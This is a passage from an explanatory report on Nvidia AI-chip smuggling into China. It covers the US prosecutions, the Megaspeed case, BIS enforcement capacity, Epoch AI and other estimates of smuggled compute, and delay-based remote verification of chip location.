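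2,107 × 8 × 0.7 kW × 2 ≈ 24 MW

That is well above the 10 megawatts at which BIS had advised exporters to be more careful. A landlord could say whether the lease existed, and a utility could say whether it was supplying anything like that much power. Servers in storage use no electricity, so a buyer could claim that it had not installed them yet, but this would become less believable with each month that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware went unused.

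### Where ordinary questions were enough

A case in Georgia shows that much simpler checks can work. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes how one defendant ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand. He signed a certificate that the servers were not for China and paid more than $20 million in advance.

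When he asked the seller to add his two associates to an email about the compliance review, the seller replied that one associate's company was based in China. The seller also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't. The sale was never completed, and a second attempt, for 500 servers through a different Thai company, also failed.

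Employees of two companies helped stop this order by asking questions, and as far as the complaint shows, no executive tried to push the sale through. The signed certificate did nothing to stop the order. The defendants, whose guilt the complaint alleges but doesn't establish, were also careless. A front company with a convincing office and someone to answer the phone might have got further.

Nvidia may have drawn a similar lesson about independence. On November 30, 2026, it said it would create a compliance post that reports to both its chief executive and its board.

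### The other prosecutions

Prosecutors have brought several more cases since 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in Texas in October 2025, and that two other men faced charges. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case in which the buyer was a real-estate company that had never taken part in a real-estate deal. Its *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* covers the arrest of two Los Angeles-area residents.

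| Case | Quantity | Stated buyer or destination | What happened to the goods, according to prosecutors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia or Singapore | Exported to China |
| Texas | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Customers in the US or in countries that needed no license | Some exported; agents detained some |
| Florida | 400 A100s, ten supercomputers with H100s, 50 H200s | A Florida real-estate company, with shipment through Malaysia and Thailand | The A100s reached China; agents stopped the rest |
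| Georgia | 750 servers, then 500 more | Companies in Thailand | Sales never completed |

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company in early October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Server counts give a clearer picture of how much hardware was involved than the dollar figures in most of the American cases.

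In the cases in the table, the declared buyer or destination did not require a license. The paperwork for the Los Angeles shipments appeared valid when they left the United States. A false statement about the customer was therefore enough to get around the rules, and the government had no application to examine before the goods left. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a license for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This lets the government examine the customer before the chips ship, but unless someone visits, officials will still rely on documents that the buyer and seller supply.

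In its releases on the New York, Texas, Florida and Georgia cases, the Justice Department describes the evidence but does not explain what first alerted investigators. The evidence included warehouse video in New York, emails and text messages in Georgia, and bank transfers from China and shipments that agents had stopped in Texas and Florida. None of this would have appeared in an export declaration. In the Georgia case, prosecutors did not file complaints until more than two years after the chip maker tried and failed to verify the buyer. Cases that reach court also provide no direct evidence about smugglers who were not caught.

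### What BIS has to work with

BIS is responsible for the visits that are supposed to catch false buyers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars in the cases with the agency's much smaller means. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what Company-1 spent on servers over two years. That budget covered licensing and enforcement for all controlled products, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips.

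At about that time BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. It carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer has the goods and is using them as declared. BIS would probably need many more staff to test hundreds of servers per site or return to the same warehouses every few months.

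Paying informants would cost less. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. A scheme as large as the one prosecutors describe needs many participants. If the indictment is right, Company-1's executives knew where the servers were going, and the logistics workers who repacked them could at least see that they were leaving. Any one of these people could have told BIS what the August audit missed.

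The incentive would be weakest when the violator is a small foreign company with no U.S. assets, because BIS may never collect a fine to share. BIS would also need enough investigators to follow up on the reports, including the false ones a reward would attract.

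## The Megaspeed case: chips imported and chips found

Trade records can reveal a discrepancy even when no insider comes forward. Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips that it keeps mainly in Malaysia and Indonesia. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarizes Bloomberg's December 2025 comparison of the company's chip imports with the number of chips Nvidia said it had located. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors used for AI, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites.

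The difference between chips imported and chips found is about 50,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that most of these are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and puts the total at about 111,000 H100e, worth about $1.7 billion. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs less than a third of that computing capacity. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported as of late November 2026.

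### What the two totals count

The number of chips that Megaspeed should still have had is:

imports − exports and sales − scrapped chips

The published import figure doesn't show how many of the chips were later found. It could also be too high if Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, because they might then appear in both countries' import records. Nvidia's figure covers hardware that Megaspeed owned, so it might leave out anything Megaspeed imported for others.

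Accounts differ on what Nvidia counted. Bloomberg's December article, which Epoch AI quotes, describes a catalog of hardware at the sites. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on a later Bloomberg article, describes a count of the chips that Nvidia's hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, which came out 50,000 too low. If Nvidia counted hardware, the chips are missing from the sites, but if it added up its partners' sales, they are missing from its records and could be in a warehouse it did not know to visit.

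The mix of chip types is also hard to reconcile with the totals. More than half of the imported chips, or over 68,000, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. That would leave over 60,000 Blackwells unlocated, which is more than the total shortfall of 50,000 chips. It would also mean that about 80,000 of the 86,000 cataloged chips were older models, but the customs records list fewer than 68,000 of those. The customs data may omit some older chips, or the Blackwell count may come from an earlier visit than the total. In any case, the 50,000 figure is a rough estimate.

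### Where the missing chips could be

Chips still in transit can explain only part of the gap between chips imported and chips found. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's permit system would have taken effect in Southeast Asia. By the time Bloomberg published, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months.

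The main exception is a batch of at least 17,544 GB300 chips, also Blackwells, that Megaspeed imported in November 2025. Nvidia was already describing the results of its checks in the middle of the month. If it had finished counting before the batch arrived, timing would account for about a third of the difference, leaving some 32,500 chips unexplained.

Nvidia's statements point to storage as the explanation. In mid-November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number outstanding.

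Some outside evidence supports this. An October 2025 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office, which relied on press reporting, mentions a Malaysian data center where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. On the other hand, Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Unopened boxes are weak evidence that the chips are inside, given the replicas alleged in the Super Micro case.

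Storage on this scale would also have been expensive, because a company that rents out chips earns nothing from those in boxes. If the chips were running somewhere instead, there would be an electricity bill. Assume that all 50,000 were B200s and use the same ratios as for the Abilene site:

50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 146 MW

As with the Super Micro servers, a landlord or a utility could confirm such a load.

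Megaspeed might also have sold some of the chips lawfully, since a sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would generally have needed no US license at the time. This would be the easiest innocent explanation to prove, because the buyer would have the chips and an invoice, but neither company mentions such a sale in its reported denials. Renting chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that was Megaspeed's best-known customer, wouldn't explain the shortfall, because rented chips stay in the building.

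The remaining explanation is diversion, and the public evidence for it is circumstantial. Cryptopolitan reports that a 2024 Megaspeed investor presentation described a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed was advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a Shanghai site. This suggests a connection worth investigating, but it does not show that any of the 50,000 chips are in Shanghai.

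Trade data show that restricted chips have reached China through Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the value of the chips missing at Megaspeed. C4ADS discusses Megaspeed separately, as a case of opaque ownership. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 missing chips were diverted.

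### Why a Singapore company needed no license

Finding every chip in Malaysia would still not show that the sales were legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A company headquartered in Singapore could buy the same chips without a license for a Malaysian data center. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its purchases could have broken the rules even if no chip entered China.

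Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites the New York Times in reporting that three weeks after the October 2023 rule, a holding company owned by a Megaspeed executive transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that it had no customers and no experience running data centers. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, then bought chips worth about 140 times those assets.

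According to McGuire, this was possible because Alibaba committed to be Megaspeed's anchor customer and the company had billions of dollars in financing, whose source he does not name. Alibaba's commitment means that Megaspeed's business depended on Chinese demand from the start. It does not establish that Alibaba controlled the company, because a commitment from such a large customer can persuade lenders to back a new company.

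The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found two employees in Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday in 2025. Cotton's letter, again relying on press reports, places most of the executives in China and the then chief executive in Shanghai. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nine months later, C4ADS concluded only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and nobody has published proof of who they are.

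For a time it was unclear how far the rule on Chinese companies abroad still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, Commerce moved to close a potential loophole it had created a year earlier, which may have led exporters to supply such companies. The wider gap, that exports to Singapore and Malaysia did not need a license based on location alone, lasted until the rule of November 2026.

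### A ban that bound one seller

The New York Times found in trade records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. McGuire identifies Megaspeed's main supplier as Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Nvidia and its customers could sell chips to Aivres without a license because US rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres could then ship servers to Megaspeed without a license because Megaspeed was on paper a Singaporean company.

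In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list. The GB300 batch, worth about $787 million, arrived five months later. McGuire writes that the chips Megaspeed received after the listing came from other Nvidia customers, potentially including Aivres. Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware points out, so a listed company can still buy from them unless they follow the list too.

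Nvidia was slow to tell the public. In November 2025, when Megaspeed was already on the list, Nvidia was still saying that the GPUs were where they were supposed to be. It also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Nvidia has also given different explanations for the ban. Huang attributed it to the inspections, while Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told a White House official that it was due to bad publicity around a former Megaspeed executive. Stanciuc reported on November 10, 2026, that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner.

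The government knew a good deal by then. In a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of commenting on an open investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarizes the timeline the two departments gave:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
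| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspect a site and interview the chief executive |
| Later | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

Commerce could have stopped the other sellers in June 2025 by adding Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires anyone shipping controlled goods to a listed company to obtain a license. It did so 17 months later, on November 23, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay and said other departments had been pushing for the listing. President Trump said his commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Commerce had also paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's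 request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and this may have contributed to the delay.

Under the listing, Commerce will normally refuse license applications for Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any occurred. McGuire questioned whether the listing blocks chip sales at all, because it lacks a footnote, common in such listings, that extends the ban to foreign-made products. BIS rejects that reading and says existing rules cover chips made abroad. Either way, the listing restricts future shipments and does not help locate the chips Megaspeed already received.

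One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the press reports.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24, 2026, that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that his government was talking with American authorities. Malaysia, where most of the chips should be, has the legal power to search for them. In December 2025 its trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations and invited anyone with credible information to come forward.

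### What Congress learned in December 2026

On December 1, members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors. Two days later, he told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee at a public hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

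Huang was more guarded in his written statement, Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, where he says he believes that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. That could be true even if smuggling were extensive, because it covers only Nvidia's own customers and what Nvidia believed about them. Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and pointed to new compliance posts, a board committee on export controls and Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for detecting smuggled chips.

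Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of misleading the public when the company said it had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that the statement was not a lie because he believed it. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he also said he did not recall anyone from the federal government questioning him about smuggling. Commerce's request for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 may have gone to other people at the company. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17.

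Senators asked Huang repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls his answers evasive and considers the number the most important thing the hearings failed to establish. Huang also argued that he could not be accountable for which companies his customers sold to. If so, Nvidia's records alone can't show how many chips Megaspeed received. McGuire wants investigators to go through the books of Nvidia and all its customers until they know how many chips went to which data centers.

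## How many chips were smuggled: the estimates and their range

Until investigators finish a count like that, any total for all smuggling will be an estimate built from scattered cases. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, enough for twenty of the 10^26 runs at once. It would also be about a third of the compute inside China, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up more than half.

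Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips were diverted abroad and how many were resold in China, then combined the two estimates. They should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

### Chips seen leaving legal channels

Epoch AI listed the diversion allegations from 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about nine tenths of the total. The other ten range from six chips, allegedly diverted by a college student, to 10,000.

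Neither the Super Micro figure nor the Megaspeed figure is an established count of chips in China, so Epoch AI uses a range for each. The Super Micro range runs from half to all of Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases, and the Megaspeed range runs from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. Epoch AI also reduces every case by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to public attention.

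A simplified version with the midpoint of each range gives:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

Dividing by different detection rates then gives the total:

| Detection rate | Total after the discounts | Total with every allegation at face value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e | 2,820,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e | 1,130,000 H100e |
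| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 350,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's own estimate of diversion comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results. The median was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces almost all of that range. Settling the Megaspeed question would matter much less, since at a 25% detection rate the total would be about 430,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

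Epoch AI gives the range of the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The model probably uses the footnote's range. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model, and the median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range. That gives 24.5% for 10% and 60%, which is exactly the median in the footnote, and 28% for 10% and 80%. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate, which is about 255,000 H100e with a 60% rate and 190,000 with an 80% rate.

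A skeptic could also argue that the discounts are too small. The Justice Department specifically says that $510 million of servers reached China, which is about 29,000 H100e at the same mix of chips. Adding all of the smaller cases and excluding Megaspeed would bring the count to 59,000 H100e. Applying the reporting discount and assuming a 25% detection rate would then give a total of about 190,000.

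Because the calculation divides by a rate and two cases dominate it, removing one of them lowers the estimate by more than that case's own chips. If Nvidia found all of Megaspeed's chips in a Malaysian warehouse, the estimate would fall by about 180,000 H100e, more than three times what the calculation attributes to Megaspeed. The rest of the fall would come from a lower estimate of smuggling by unidentified people, though there is little reason why their activity should depend on where Megaspeed's chips are.

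### Is 25% a reasonable detection rate?

Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smuggling also involves false accounts and front companies. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deliveries. The Super Micro case supports that argument, because the investigation reached back over two years of sales.

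The comparison is weaker in other ways. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion their ordinary work misses, but nobody has a random sample of chips. Victims of corporate fraud, such as shareholders, lose money and complain, but the buyer and seller of smuggled chips both get what they want.

BIS's limited means also keep the rate down. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the agency's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders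 say* quoted a source as saying that cases "died inside Commerce". If so, officials knew about some smuggling that never became a public allegation, and the rate that matters for Epoch AI's method is lower than the rate at which investigators noticed smuggling.

Very large schemes, however, are probably easier to find than small ones because they leave customs records and involve many employees, and a single detection rate for all cases ignores this. If half of the large-scale smuggling has come to light but only a tenth of the rest, extrapolating from the two big cases gives about 260,000 H100e, and from the ten small ones about 240,000. The total of 500,000 is near Epoch AI's median for diversion, but almost half of it would have moved through small dealers, whom indictments rarely reach.

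### Dealers inside China

Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can call and ask about stock. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and was in contact with 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

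Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms themselves and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the others, which implies:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

They call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several brokers may be advertising the same stock. But the largest buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers, without using listings.

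Their model of the market multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. They took the Journal's 70 vendors, which was close to what their own searches found, and assumed that the true number could be half or double, for a range of 38 to 150. For sales they assumed 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, again taking the square root of the product, gives:

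75 vendors × 1,565 chips a year ≈ 117,000 chips

The full simulation gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a 90% range from roughly 17,000 to almost 800,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, whose highest assumed value is 59 times the lowest. The evidence for sales per vendor consists of deals that reporters happened to hear about.

Epoch AI kept the vendor numbers for 2024 and widened them to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It allowed for much bigger dealers from April to July 2025, when the US was blocking the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in that period, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers of this kind, and scaled the result up to cover buyers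 who arrange their own imports.

In one deal, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 H100s for a company in eastern China. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection. William helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks after the chips arrived, they left for China. Unlike the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case, these were real chips, so switching them on would not have exposed the plan.

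Buyers leave records too, but very few. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers without the proper credentials had bundled them into much larger contracts. These purchases are good evidence that restricted chips reach end users, but they can't be used to estimate the total, because the data covers only six months of government records and only contracts that name the chips.

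### How the two halves become one number

Epoch AI's resale calculation gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws one value for diversion and one for resale and averages them, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

This produces a combined median of 660,000, which is higher than the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 even though the lower number has more weight. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging pulls the median up toward them. Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

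The narrower range from averaging the two estimates is justified only if their errors are independent and tend to cancel. The errors are partly independent, since a wrong detection rate doesn't affect the count of vendors. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. Giving each estimate an equal chance of being right, instead of averaging them, produces a 90% range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e, which better reflects how little anyone knows.

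### Three estimates that share a market model

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts smuggling at 452,000 H100e through 2025. All the figures below are in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
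| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Through 2025 | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because they share data. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from Grunewald and Fist and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from the same paper. If the dealers reporters reached in 2024 were unusual, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

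The estimates differ partly because of how they account for the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips estimated for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, but Grunewald and Fist's mix includes many older A100s and comes to only about 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more of the newer B200s than ChinaTalk does.

News of a single case can also change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro indictment to 312,000 after it. Grunewald and Fist, writing nine months before the indictment, gave only about a 20% chance that smugglers were using a second, larger route in 2024. On that route, smugglers would run real cloud companies in third countries, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send a large share of them to China. Megaspeed would be an example if the suspicions about it are correct.

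Older forecasts look far too low. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of chips in 2023 and estimated that a serious effort could move 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 280,000 chips, roughly fifty times their central figure and above the top of their range.

Customs records provide the best check that doesn't use the vendor model. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap if smugglers misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia but declare them in China, where they have less to fear from customs.

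At the Super Micro case's price of about $18,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 H100e. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher, the figure would be 90,000 to 120,000. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone. Still, the gap covers only one route through one country, and it makes the lowest estimates of the total harder to believe.

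### What Nvidia denied and then accepted

Nvidia long disputed that much smuggling took place. It said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and Huang had dismissed smuggling reports as "fake news". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said Huang dropped that argument in a closed-door interview on December 1, 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). Huang made his public admission to senators two days later.

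The admission rebuts the claim that the press invented large-scale smuggling, but it does not narrow the range of estimates. If Nvidia knew its partners' sales by serial number, it could test Epoch AI's figures against its own, but it has published no such comparison.

The estimates are also uncertain because most of the allegations are still unproved, and Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties. An H100e total also doesn't show how much of the hardware works together. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips if a large cluster had problems, and chips that dealers sell in lots of 200 or 300 may never be in one building. The 10^26 run needs about 30,000 connected H100s, so it would require a buyer on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case, or one who accumulated chips over time.

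### Compute that the smuggling totals leave out

Smuggling is only one of the ways Chinese companies get compute. ChinaTalk estimated all of them through 2025:

| Source | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
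| Smuggled | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |

Smuggled chips make up roughly a sixth of the total of about 2.8 million H100e. Substituting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise that share to a little over a fifth. ChinaTalk reached nearly the same total separately, starting from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models. Its analysis supports the total but not the split between smuggled and rented chips, since a model could run on either.

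Renting is the largest and most uncertain source of China's compute. Much of the rented compute is in large Southeast Asian clusters with newer chips than China can legally import. Counts of Chinese-made chips are more certain, but the chips may perform below their specifications. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is well below the five million H100e that Google alone had at the end of 2025.

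### After December 2025

None of these three estimates covers 2026, when the incentives for smuggling changed. Commerce approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If most of these are H200s, at about one H100e each, the approved chips would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. It is unclear how many have arrived. Several hundred thousand H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in late November, so smugglers probably still have a market. The licenses also don't help buyers who want Blackwell chips, which the Financial Times found were the most sought-after on the black market in 2025.

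Seizures show that smuggling continued. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a shipment declared as computer parts (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The shipment was worth $13 million, which at the Super Micro price is about 700 H100e, or a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

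Extending the estimate to 2026 would also require a new detection rate. Prosecutors, journalists and congressional committees have paid far more attention to smuggling this year than in 2024, so known cases may now be a larger share of the total. Applying the old 25% rate could make smuggling appear to rise when only scrutiny had increased.

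## Checking a chip's location remotely

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because, after the first sale, usually only the owner knows where a chip is. Inspectors visit rarely, and the Super Micro case suggests that an owner can stage what they see. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want chips' locations checked over the internet. The leading method, delay-based or "ping-based" location verification, measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and come back.

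### What a round trip can prove

The check needs a trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, and a chip that holds a secret cryptographic key. One round has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The landmark checks the signature against a record of the chip's key.

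The owner can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time, and a machine without the key can't sign it. The reply time *t* then limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

The speed of light, *c*, is about 300,000 km per second, and the division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds:

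300,000 km/s × 0.008 s ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

The chip could be in Singapore, most of Malaysia or western Indonesia. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A 40-millisecond reply is consistent with any location within 6,000 km, so the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. The check can confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't prove that the owner moved it, so somebody has to follow up on the chips whose location it doesn't confirm.

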